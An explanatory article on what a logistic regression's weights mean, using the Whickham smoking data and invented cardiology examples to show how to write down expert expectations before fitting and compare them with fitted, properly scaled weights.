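# Checking a linear classifier's weights against expert knowledge, and whether the weights explain its decisions

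## What a linear classifier's weights say, and three claims made from them

A linear classifier is a formula for sorting cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It multiplies each measured property of a case by a number, adds up the products and assigns a class based on the total. Lenders, doctors and courts use such formulas. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its credit models by logistic regression, a linear classifier, and gives ease of interpretation as a reason. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that physicians have created hundreds of point scores of the same form.

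Because the formula is a list of weights, an expert in the field can check it. A doctor who expects smoking to raise the risk of death can check whether the weight on smoking is positive. People commonly interpret a weight in three quite different ways, and what a match or mismatch proves depends on which interpretation is right.

### From attributes to a probability

An *attribute* is one measured input to the classifier, such as a person's age or the presence of a word in a letter. The *weight*, or coefficient, is the learned number by which the classifier multiplies that attribute. The *intercept* is a constant that the classifier adds for every case. With attributes x₁ to xₘ, weights w₁ to wₘ and intercept b, the *score* of a case is

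score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

Logistic regression treats this score as *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure. Turning the relation round gives the logistic function, which converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and positive scores to higher probabilities.

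The weights come from past cases with known outcomes. A fitting program searches for the intercept and weights that minimise a loss, which is larger when the formula gives a lower probability to the recorded outcomes. Many programs add a penalty on the size or number of the weights to this loss. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes this *regularisation* as a way to limit the model's complexity. Ordinary fitting doesn't use experts' beliefs about the attributes, so those beliefs can later serve as a separate check.

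A made-up classifier for the risk of some illness has an intercept of −4, a weight of 0.04 per year of age, and a weight of 0.9 for smoking, which counts as 1 for a smoker and 0 for anyone else. A 70-year-old smoker scores −4 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.43. If the classifier's users flag everyone above 0.5, they will not flag this person, because a smoker's probability doesn't reach 0.5 until age 77.5.

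A weight is the change in the score when its attribute increases by one unit and the other attributes stay the same. Smoking adds 0.9 to the score at any age, which multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.46. Its effect on the probability varies with age. At 70, the probability is 0.43 for a smoker and 0.23 for a non-smoker, a gap of 19 percentage points. At 40, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.08, a gap of about 10 points. The size of a weight also depends on the attribute's unit. The age weight is 0.04 when age is measured in years, but it would be 0.4 if age were measured in decades. A 22.5-year increase in age raises the score as much as smoking does.

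Guidotti and colleagues distinguish the weights, which are the same for everyone and describe the model globally, from weight times value, which describes one case. For the 70-year-old smoker, those products are 2.8 for age and 0.9 for smoking. Such products are the simplest form of an attribute's *contribution* to a score. The 2.8 is age's contribution compared with a person aged zero, and other baselines give other figures.

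### Association overall and among similar people

"The other attributes stay where they are" describes the model's arithmetic. In the training data, attributes vary together. Smokers and non-smokers, for example, also differ in age and much else. Two kinds of association therefore need separate names. The *marginal association* of an attribute with the outcome is how the two vary together, ignoring every other attribute. The *conditional association* is how they vary together among cases that are alike in the model's other attributes.

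A survey of 1,314 women in Whickham, near Newcastle upon Tyne, shows how much the two can differ. Researchers recorded in 1972–74 whether each woman smoked, and found out twenty years later who had died. Appleton, French and Vanderpump published the counts in 1996, according to SMPracticals' *Survival and Smoking*, which documents a data set for the statistical language R. The age bands below combine the seven listed in *Does smoking increase life expectancy?*, a worked example on the same data.

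| Age at first interview | Smokers who died | Non-smokers who died |
|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 19 of 288 (6.6%) | 13 of 340 (3.8%) |
| 45–64 | 78 of 245 (31.8%) | 52 of 199 (26.1%) |
| 65 and over | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 165 of 193 (85.5%) |
| All ages | 139 of 582 (23.9%) | 230 of 732 (31.4%) |

The bottom row shows the marginal association, in which the smokers did better. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, since *Rothman diagrams*, a journal article on the geometry of confounding, gives it a p-value of 0.0024. The upper rows show the conditional association given age band, and in each of them the smokers did worse, though only slightly among the oldest. The smokers did better overall because a smaller share of them were old. Only 49 of the 582 smokers were 65 or over, compared with 193 of the 732 non-smokers, and most women of that age had died twenty years later whether they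 smoked or not.

The weight for smoking in a logistic regression also changes sign when age is added. With smoking as the only attribute, the weight can be calculated by hand. The smokers' odds of death were 139/443, or 0.314, and the non-smokers' were 230/502, or 0.458. The ratio is 0.685, and its logarithm is the weight, −0.379. *Whickham data*, an online analysis of the counts, gets the same weight from the fitting program. When the analysis adds age band, numbered 1 to 3, as a second attribute, the weight for smoking becomes +0.221. This second weight is less certain, because its 95% interval, expressed as an odds ratio, runs from 0.90 to 1.73 and so includes 1, which would mean no association.

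Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* groups it with suppression, in which an attribute unrelated to the outcome gets a weight because it removes noise from another attribute. Both the size and the sign of the weight of smoking therefore depend on which other attributes are in the model. In Lipton's hypothetical example, vaccination might have a positive or a negative association with the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has attributes for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

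### Three claims from one number

Someone who cites the made-up classifier's smoking weight of 0.9 may be making a claim about the classifier, about people, or about the effect of an action. The first claim is that changing the smoking entry from 1 to 0, with age unchanged, lowers the score by 0.9. The second is that, among people of the same age, smokers have about two and a half times the odds of the illness. The third is that a particular smoker's risk would have been lower if they had never smoked.

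The first claim is true by construction, because the formula is the classifier, and anyone with the intercept and the two weights can reproduce every score it will ever give. No fact about the world could change this, and neither could bad fitting. The documentation for InterpretML, a software library that presents logistic regression as a readable "glassbox" model, includes a worked example, *Linear Model*, that fits a classifier to breast cancer data. The program stops after 3,000 steps with a warning that it has not yet reached the best weights, and the example then plots the weights it stopped at as explanations. These weights describe exactly what this classifier computes, but what they suggest about breast cancer depends partly on where the program happened to stop.

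For the second claim to hold, the cases must also resemble the population of interest, there must be enough of them, and the log-odds must change roughly linearly with each attribute. The Whickham counts depart slightly from this last condition. Among non-smokers, the log-odds of death rise by 2.2 from the first age band to the second and by 2.8 from the second to the third, while the fitted model has a single weight of 2.40 for both steps. A penalty during fitting also moves the weights away from the associations, because it shrinks the weights.

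Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a case in which the second reading is sound. A researcher wants to know how pupils' marks in Portuguese and mathematics are related, and fits a linear model with one attribute to data from Portuguese schools, where marks run from 0 to 20. The model predicts a mathematics mark of 10.46 for a pupil with an average mark in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for each mark above that average, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for the weight. The researcher may read 0.77 as the strength of the association, but Freiesleben and colleagues insist that this reading holds only as far as the modelling assumptions do. They call this use of a model *scientific inference* and distinguish it from *model audit*, which examines the model for its own sake. They complain that research on interpretable machine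 learning often treats the two as the same.

Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) take a harsher view, from medical statistics, in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*. They divide research questions into descriptive, predictive and causal ones, and argue that the meaning of a coefficient should be clear before anyone fits the model. One of their examples is a study Carlin worked on as a young statistician, which used 282 cases of a bowel blockage in small children to predict whether an air enema would clear it. The published table gave a palpable lump in the abdomen an odds ratio of 2.43, which is a weight of 0.89, with a footnote on how to interpret such ratios when the other variables are held constant. They now reject that interpretation because the study aimed to predict and a mechanical procedure had chosen the attributes by statistical significance. In their view, the numbers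 are "simply coefficients" for use in a prediction algorithm. In a sample of 57 papers from three clinical journals in June 2022, they found some misuse of this general kind in 25 of the 36 that used regression.

These two positions are closer than they seem. The researcher with the school marks chose a question first and then a model to fit it, whereas the enema study used the data to select attributes and then looked for a meaning in those that remained. Most classifiers whose weights people compare with expert knowledge resemble the one in the enema study. They were built to predict, so the second claim is a hypothesis that must be justified separately for them.

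In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat explanations as statistics, meaning small summaries of large objects, and ask which question each one answers. The coefficients of the linear model that best approximates a dataset summarize the data, while an explanation of a classifier summarizes a function. A linear classifier's weights are both kinds of summary, so the two are easy to confuse unless readers say which one they mean.

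The third claim needs everything the second does, and also assumptions about causes that no fitting program can check. Lipton points out that an unobserved cause may always lie behind both the attribute and the outcome. If the women of Whickham who smoked were also poorer, part of the +0.221 could be due to poverty, and the age bands would not reveal it. A weight can also be useful without having a causal interpretation. Models that predict reoffending rely on past offences, which are a sign of whatever causes future ones. The past offences are not themselves the cause, as Rudin (2025) observes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

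### Faithful and plausible

Researchers who study explanations of machine learning models use two terms to distinguish how a classifier works from what an expert finds convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output, and *plausible* if it convinces people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions of both terms.

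An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. In the Whickham data, the weight of −0.379 for smoking faithfully describes the one-attribute classifier, which does give smokers a lower risk, but no doctor would find it plausible. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They also warn against taking usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. A tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the classifier worked.

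Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. When a panel of doctors agrees that smoking, age and blood pressure have the right signs, their agreement shows that the weights are plausible. It doesn't make the weights more faithful, because they were already completely faithful before the doctors saw them. The agreement may bear on the second claim and perhaps the third.

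Jacovi and Goldberg also advise readers to treat any model's "inherent interpretability" as a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks for language that many had taken for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. A linear classifier takes little work to verify, but the check is still needed. If the software rescales age before multiplying, so that one unit is a standard deviation of 15 years, a displayed weight of 0.6 means 0.6 per 15 years, not 0.6 per year. And if a report lists only the ten largest weights out of 5,000, the list is only partly faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree because a summary always loses something.

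### Rudin, Lipton and whether a linear model is readable

Rudin makes the best-known argument for using models that people can read directly. Many developers train a model too complicated to follow and then build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that the second model must be wrong somewhere, since if it matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misleads in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that always gives the same answers might reach them from different attributes. Rudin makes this criticism of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The linear model had a weight for race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But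 the weight belonged to ProPublica's model, and in Rudin's view COMPAS itself may well make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal record.

Models that are readable by design avoid this difficulty, because their explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". Rudin states explicitly that "explanation" here means how the model works, not how the world works, so the argument supports only the first of the three claims. One of Rudin's examples is a linear classifier small enough for an index card. It uses five yes-or-no attributes to estimate the chance of arrest within three years of release. Four of them, such as release between the ages of 18 and 24, add one point each, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. The printed risks, which range from 11.9% at −1 points to 95.3% at 4, are the values of the logistic function with an intercept of −1 and weights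 of plus or minus 1.

Two years earlier, Lipton had questioned whether linear models deserve their reputation for being interpretable, a word he took to cover several properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person can go through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if one understands the training procedure, for instance by proving that it arrives at a unique solution. Linear models do well on algorithmic transparency, but they stop being simulatable when they have very many attributes, and stop being decomposable when the attributes are heavily processed. The two-attribute classifier above takes a minute to work through by hand, but a compact neural network might be easier to follow than a linear classifier with a weight for each of 50,000 words. Linear models also often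 need heavily processed attributes to compete. Lipton reports that in work on clinical records they came near the accuracy of neural networks only with elaborately engineered attributes, while the networks used nearly raw measurements that a clinician would recognise.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its individual decisions take less computation to answer. Linear models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks by that definition, on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check). This satisfies Lipton's demand that every claim of interpretability should fix a definition, but it doesn't answer the objection about people, because a computer can answer such questions quickly for a model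 with 50,000 weights, which no person could take in.

Lipton's objection is weaker against Rudin's position than it may seem, since Rudin never defends linear models as such. In the 2018 paper, Rudin calls for sparse models with meaningful attributes, cites the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, and denies that any single definition of interpretability will suit every field. Linear models that meet these requirements pass Lipton's tests, but how often they are accurate enough is still disputed. Rudin holds that they usually are on tables of meaningful attributes, and the 2025 restatement narrows this claim to noisy problems, where identical cases can have different outcomes. Rudin grants that very large neural networks dominate for images and language, where the right answer is seldom in doubt.

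In the restatement, Rudin also concedes that plain linear models are often too simple. A linear weight for age changes the score by the same amount for every year of life, and Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or health care for which that is appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off. Rudin prefers small decision trees and sparse *additive models*, which replace each weight with a curve and still add up the results. By this standard, the made-up classifier, with its weight of 0.04 for every year from 20 to 90, is easy to read but probably wrong about age. However, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that additive models with nearly equal accuracy can give quite different pictures of the same data when the attributes overlap, and they urge restraint in calling such models interpretable.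 Linear classifiers are also additive models and have the same weakness.

Rudin's strongest evidence for readable weights comes from working with experts who could read them. Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records that went back to the 1880s. More complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could comment on the logistic regression models, and their comments led the team to find faults in the data and define the problem better. Rudin credits this exchange with a gain in accuracy that no change of algorithm had produced, but doesn't say how large it was.

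## Writing down what experts expect before seeing the weights

The power company's engineers commented on the manhole models after seeing them. That order works well for finding faults in the data but badly for testing whether the weights agree with expert knowledge, because someone who has already seen a weight can usually find a reason for it. For example, smoking had a weight of −0.379 in the one-attribute Whickham classifier. An epidemiologist who saw this number would correctly point out that the smokers were younger. If the weight had been positive, the same epidemiologist would have said, also correctly, that smoking causes fatal diseases, so neither sign could have counted against the classifier.

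Hindsight bias is the feeling that a known result was predictable all along. Experts can guard against it by writing down and dating their expectations before anyone fits the model.

It is easy to give a convincing reason for a bad weight. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) asked language models for the weights in a linear formula for yearly income. One reply gave age a weight of $15,000 per year of age and called this "a plausible rate of income growth in many careers". With the reply's intercept of −$100,000, a 65-year-old tenant would earn $875,000 a year. The weight has the right sign and the reason for it is sensible, so a reader who saw only the explanation would not notice the error.

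Doctors' accounts of their own past decisions can also mislead. In *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce (1990) report that after rheumatologists had judged a series of patients, their descriptions of how they weighed the evidence explained only 34% of the variance in their judgments. Regression models fitted to the doctors' earlier judgments explained 88% of the variance in their judgments of new patients.

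### Signs, ranks, ranges and zeros

An expert can state an expectation in several forms, and the more precise forms need more decisions in advance.

| Form | Example | What would contradict it | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Smoking has a positive weight | A negative weight | Which outcome the software codes as 1 |
| Rank | Smoking has a larger weight than diabetes | A smaller weight | A common scale for the attributes |
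| Range | Smoking has a weight between 0.5 and 1.0 | A weight outside the range | The unit, and the strength of any penalty |
| Zero | The last digit of the patient's record number has a weight between −0.1 and 0.1 | A weight outside the band | How close to zero counts as zero |

The sign of a weight is the easiest thing for experts to predict, and it stays the same when the units change, but a random guess is right half the time. A predicted range can catch a weight that has the right sign but an absurd size. However, regularisation shrinks weights, so a heavily penalised classifier's weight can fall outside a range that describes the association correctly. A prediction of zero needs a tolerance band because ordinary fitting almost never produces a weight of exactly zero. Such predictions are useful for catching faults in the data. For example, if the last digit of a record number has a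 large weight, the hospital may have numbered its patients by ward.

Yamaoka and colleagues' benchmark shows why units matter. In raw units, the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a network of credit-card data were about 60 times further from the reference coefficients than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A few attributes with very large coefficients dominated that distance. After Yamaoka and colleagues rescaled the coefficients in each equation to a common length, Gemini's distance was 1.00 and Llama's was 2.05. Gemini also ordered the coefficients correctly slightly more often. The benchmark orders them from most negative to most positive, whereas an expert who ranks attributes by importance usually ignores the sign, so the sheet should specify which ranking it uses.

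### Asking for a conditional association

Most of what experts know from practice is about marginal associations, because a doctor sees smokers and non-smokers with all their other differences. A weight in a classifier with several attributes describes a conditional association, with the other attributes held fixed, and the Whickham data show that this can have the opposite sign to the marginal one.

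For a classifier that uses smoking and age, "Is smoking associated with death?" is a badly worded question. An expert could answer it from the marginal association, the conditional association or a belief about causes, and the answer wouldn't show which. A better question is: "Two women in Whickham are both 50, and only one of them smokes. Which is more likely to die within twenty years, or are their chances the same?" If the classifier has more attributes, the question should list all of them.

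However, the question put to experts should not say "all else being equal". The classifier has no attribute for income, so its smoking weight includes whatever difference in income usually goes with smoking at a given age. An expert who imagines two equally rich women would leave that difference out.

Even a question that asks for an attribute's effect with the others held fixed may get an answer that describes its effect when considered alone. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked language models for the weights they expected in a regression on ten attributes of diabetes patients. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the marginal slopes, which come from ten separate one-attribute regressions, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the conditional slopes, which come from the regression on all ten. For other data, Zou and Liu reworded the question to supply every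 correlation between the attributes and ask explicitly for each effect with the others held fixed. On Californian house prices, the gap between marginal and conditional slopes accounted for 98% of the squared error before the change and 96% after it.

One might hope to convert marginal answers into conditional ones by calculation. In a linear regression with two attributes, each with a standard deviation of 1 and correlated at r, the slopes m₁ and m₂ of the attributes taken alone are

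m₁ = w₁ + r·w₂ and m₂ = w₂ + r·w₁

so that w₁ = (m₁ − r·m₂) / (1 − r²), and likewise for w₂. Suppose r is 0.9 and the true weights are 0.5 and 0. The marginal slopes are then 0.50 and 0.45. An expert who answers 0.50 and 0.55 has made one error of 0.10, but the formula turns these answers into weights of 0.03 and 0.53, which credits the wrong attribute with nearly everything. When Zou and Liu converted the language models' answers in this way and used them to help fit regressions to 20 cases, prediction errors rose by 13% to 33% on the four datasets they tried.

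It is safer to ask both questions and record both answers. The marginal answer can be compared with a one-attribute table of the data. An expert who has just given that answer is also less likely to repeat it when asked about people who are otherwise alike.

### Published estimates, scoring rules and panels

Published studies often report odds ratios, whose logarithms can serve as expected weights. This works only if the study adjusted for roughly the same attributes as the classifier and had a reason for choosing them. The enema study's ratio for a palpable lump would therefore give a poor expected weight. *Distribird* (2026) describes a tool that automatically collects published estimates, weights each by relevance, fits a distribution to them and flags questions the literature doesn't cover.

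Existing scoring rules, such as the index card for predicting rearrest, are useful because each item's points are already conditional on the other items. They give signs and relative sizes directly, though rounding to whole points makes the sizes less precise. They also reflect the population and the mistakes in the data used to build them. If a new classifier is trained on the same records as the old rule, their agreement only shows that two fits to the same data are similar.

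A panel of experts can answer the exact question. The best-known formal procedure is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. As *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) outlines it, the experts receive training, make individual assessments, discuss them and reach a consensus. The organisers then fit a probability distribution to that consensus. Researchers have turned to language models mainly because this process takes time and money.

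*How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) compares two sources of starting values for models of adverse events in clinical trials: a language model and a pooled analysis of earlier trials. The language model's values with 80% of the data gave predictions at least as good as the pooled analysis with all the data. But good predictions don't show that any single expected weight was close to the truth.

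### How far off language models are

Zou and Liu described each attribute to a language model that couldn't see the data, and asked it for a best guess and a standard deviation for every weight, with one sentence of reasoning. They calculated the distance between the guesses and the reference weights as the square root of the summed squared differences. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, along with the distance if every guess were zero, for comparison.

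| Data | Distance of the guesses | Distance of all zeros | Signs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices, partly simulated | 1.10 | 1.49 | 6 of 8 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.76 | 0.85 | 6 of 10 |
| Breast cancer | 2.70 | 3.58 | 7 of 10 |
| Test with randomly drawn weights | 1.07 | 1.20 | 5 of 6 |

The guesses were only modestly better than guessing zero for every weight. Matching signs can be misleading. In the bottom row, five of six signs matched even though a computer had drawn the weights at random, so no knowledge could have helped. On real data, the reference weights come from a regression on the full dataset and are themselves uncertain. For diabetes, the uncertainty in the distance is about 0.26. Much of the distance also arises because the guesses describe how each feature relates to the outcome on its own, while the weights describe that relationship with the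 other features held fixed. A newer Gemini model reduced the distance on the Californian data to 0.67 but did no better on breast cancer.

A language model's knowledge enters its answers through the attribute names. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude answered zero for every weight. When they kept the names and shuffled the descriptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still gave nearly the same answers on 17 of 28 problems. A misleading attribute name can therefore produce a misleading expectation even if the description is correct.

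Language models may also remember published analyses, since many test datasets are decades old. To avoid this, Zou and Liu used 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the models to have seen. Gemini's guesses were 0.46 from the reference weights, compared with 0.68 for guessing zero for every weight. Zou and Liu also wrote three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, without stating the formulas. Gemini gave every relevant attribute the right sign and every irrelevant one a weight of exactly zero, but the sizes of the other weights were still wrong. For a sheet of expectations, this favours asking language models which weights should be positive, negative or zero.

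Language models give unreliable ranges. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, requesting ranges that would contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not consistently improve this. Hobor and colleagues corrected most of this shortfall by widening the ranges based on past errors, but that requires similar questions with known answers.

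Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't help. In Zou and Liu's tests, the average of 20 answers on diabetes was as far from the reference weights as a single answer. The errors of models from Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.89 to 0.99. Twenty answers from one model, or answers from both companies' models, should therefore count as little more than one opinion.

Other researchers use such guesses as *priors*, which are beliefs about the weights that enter the fitting itself. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, collected 50 sets of guesses from each of twelve variants of six language models. Ordinary regularisation penalises a weight for being far from zero. One of their versions instead adds to the loss

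(λ/2) × Σ (wⱼ − μⱼ)² / σⱼ²

where μⱼ is the average guess for attribute j, σⱼ is the spread of the guesses and λ sets the overall strength. They tested the resulting models on populations that differed from the training data, and the guesses improved predictions on four of five datasets. To find out whether the content of the guesses mattered, they moved the guesses to the wrong attributes or flipped signs at random. The real guesses did significantly better than these corrupted ones in 20 of 24 comparisons.

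All twelve variants also agreed on the sign of the most important attribute in each of the four datasets where priors helped. Langseth and colleagues had written hints about the expected signs into the questions, which makes this agreement less impressive.

In Zou and Liu's wider test of 18 problems, with 20 training cases each, guesses used as priors clearly helped on six and clearly hurt on four. Even when priors improve prediction, they spoil the comparison with experts, because a weight that the fitting has pulled towards an expectation isn't independent evidence for it. The comparison therefore requires keeping the written expectations out of the fitting.

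### Whether experts know their own weights

Judgment researchers can compare what experts say they do with what they actually do. They give a doctor several dozen written cases, each with the same list of measurements, and ask for a score for each case. They then regress the scores on the measurements to find the weights that best reproduce the doctor's scores. Kirwan and colleagues report one test in which doctors' scores for written cases correlated at about 0.9 with their scores for the real patients.

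Two rheumatologists who shared a clinic gave similar accounts of how they judged arthritis severity, but regressions on their scores for 50 written cases showed that one relied heavily on the patient's overall assessment while the other ignored it. Two other doctors described how they diagnosed middle-ear infection. Their descriptions implied that they would agree on 80% of cases, but rules fitted to their actual diagnoses predicted agreement on only 58%. Kirwan and colleagues also say that experts' stated weights may predict their judgments no better than equal weights would.

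These findings concern doctors' knowledge of their own habits, but a doctor who describes those habits badly might still know which signs point to severe disease. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) tests this second kind of knowledge, using data from the 1950s. Twenty-nine clinicians had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using a personality questionnaire. The patients' clinics had diagnosed each of them as psychotic or neurotic, mostly from behaviour. Ganzach fitted one regression to the clinics' diagnoses and a separate one to each clinician's ratings.

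In the regression on the diagnoses, high scores on the questionnaire's neurotic scales counted against psychosis, with a weight of −0.85, compared with 1.07 for the psychotic scales. All 29 clinicians gave the psychotic scales a positive weight, but only 20 gave the neurotic scales a significantly negative one, and six gave them a significantly positive one. The sign affected accuracy. One clinician's ratings, with a weight of −1.05 on the neurotic scales, correlated at 0.39 with the diagnoses, while another's, with a weight of +0.50, correlated at only 0.14.

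Ganzach suggests that the correlation between the two scales (0.51) may have misled the six. Patients with high neurotic scores also tended to have high psychotic scores, so a high neurotic score could itself look like a sign of psychosis. If so, experienced people made a mistake similar to the language models' confusion of marginal and conditional associations.

When measurements are correlated, very different weights can reproduce a doctor's scores almost equally well, so a gap between stated and fitted weights may come partly from the regression. Kirwan and colleagues accept standardised weights as a measure of importance only when the measurements are nearly uncorrelated, and Ganzach merged the questionnaire's eleven scales into three averages for this reason. Later researchers objected to the field's reliance on correlations, which don't show how large the errors are. If a judge's scores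 are all 20 points too high, they still correlate perfectly with the true values.

Judges' inconsistency also limits the results. When seven physicians scored duplicate cases, their two sets of scores correlated at only 0.76, and no account of a doctor's weights could explain the differences between scores for duplicate cases. Finally, a regression can match a judge's decisions without describing the judge's reasoning, as the psychologist Paul Hoffman argued in 1960.

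When an expert's expectation doesn't match a classifier's weight, the expert may still be wrong, so the sheet should record enough about each expectation for someone to check it.

### Recording disagreement

Experts should write their answers separately before they talk, because discussion can hide a difference without settling it. In one of the studies that Kirwan and colleagues describe, two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.63. After they discussed the cases for an hour, the correlation was 0.64. It rose to 0.76 only after each had seen the weights fitted to both their judgments.

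The simplest numerical summary is the average and variance of the answers. If five experts expect weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.05 (a standard deviation of 0.22). The average can mislead when opposite answers cancel. Ten of Ganzach's clinicians gave the questionnaire's scales for defensive answering a significantly negative weight, and eight gave them a significantly positive one. The weight in the clinicians' averaged ratings was −0.04, which looks like a shared belief that these scales don't matter.

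Unanimous answers can look like certainty. In Langseth and colleagues' study, one language model gave identical answers in all 50 sets for four of eleven attributes of Boston housing. Because the spread was zero, the study's formula held those weights almost exactly at the guessed values. Experts who trained together may agree for equally poor reasons. It is therefore better to keep the individual answers and report how many experts gave each sign beside any average.

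### A completed sheet

The sheet below is an invented example for a logistic regression that predicts whether adults aged 40 to 79 will have a first heart attack within ten years (coded as 1). Five cardiologists filled it in separately, before the model was fitted and without seeing the data. For each of the eight attributes, they compared two people who differed only in that attribute. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest of their five best guesses. The ranks ignore sign and compare a change of one standard deviation in each attribute.

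| Attribute and unit | Expected sign | Experts giving that sign | Rank | Range for the weight | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, per 10 years | + | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | None |
| Systolic blood pressure, per 20 mmHg | + | 5 of 5 | 2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | None |
| Smoking, yes or no | + | 5 of 5 | 3 | 0.5 to 1.0 | None |
| LDL cholesterol, per 1 mmol/l | + | 5 of 5 | 4 | 0.15 to 0.4 | None |
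| HDL cholesterol, per 0.4 mmol/l | − | 5 of 5 | 5 | −0.4 to −0.1 | None |
| Diabetes, yes or no | + | 5 of 5 | 6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | None |
| Parent with early heart disease, yes or no | + | 4 of 5 | 7 | 0 to 0.6 | One expects zero, since blood pressure and cholesterol already reflect family risk |
| Regular exercise, yes or no | − | 3 of 5 | 8 | −0.4 to 0 | Two expect zero, since exercise works mainly through the other attributes |

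Diabetes has a larger weight than blood pressure but ranks below it because few people in this population have diabetes, so one standard deviation is only about 0.3 of the change from no to yes. A fitted weight of +0.3 for exercise would contradict all five cardiologists' predictions, while a weight of zero would contradict only three. A weight of 0.2 for smoking would have the expected sign but fall outside the expected range, so signs and ranges need separate scores.

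## Making the weights comparable and scoring their agreement with the experts

Suppose a hospital now fits the logistic regression that the five cardiologists had in mind when they filled in their sheet, using no penalty. The table below shows the resulting weights, which are invented, like the sheet. The last column is each weight times its attribute's standard deviation, which is how much the score changes for a typical difference between patients.

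| Attribute and unit | Fitted weight | Standard deviation in that unit | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, per 10 years | 0.62 | 1.1 | 0.68 |
| Systolic blood pressure, per 20 mmHg | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Smoking, yes or no | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| LDL cholesterol, per 1 mmol/l | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| HDL cholesterol, per 0.4 mmol/l | −0.22 | 1.0 | −0.22 |
| Diabetes, yes or no | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
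| Parent with early heart disease, yes or no | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Regular exercise, yes or no | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The weight for exercise has the wrong sign, and the weight for smoking is below the cardiologists' range of 0.5 to 1.0. Either could be a real disagreement. But weights also depend on data-recording choices that have nothing to do with the heart, such as the unit for cholesterol or the code for a missing value.

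### Units and standard deviations

A weight is larger when its attribute is measured in a larger unit, as the change from years to decades showed for age. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives the example of regressing the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

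The hospital's LDL weight also depends on the unit of measurement. American laboratories report LDL in milligrams per decilitre, and 1 mmol/l is about 38.7 mg/dl, so the weight of 0.32 would become 0.0083. LDL's weight would drop from fourth-largest in the table to by far the smallest, but every patient's predicted risk would stay the same.

Analysts therefore usually rank attributes by weight times standard deviation. On that scale, diabetes falls from first place to fifth and LDL rises from fourth to second. The cardiologists ranked the attributes for a change of one standard deviation, so their ranks should be compared with the last column. Their ranges refer to the units on the sheet, so those should be compared with the raw weights.

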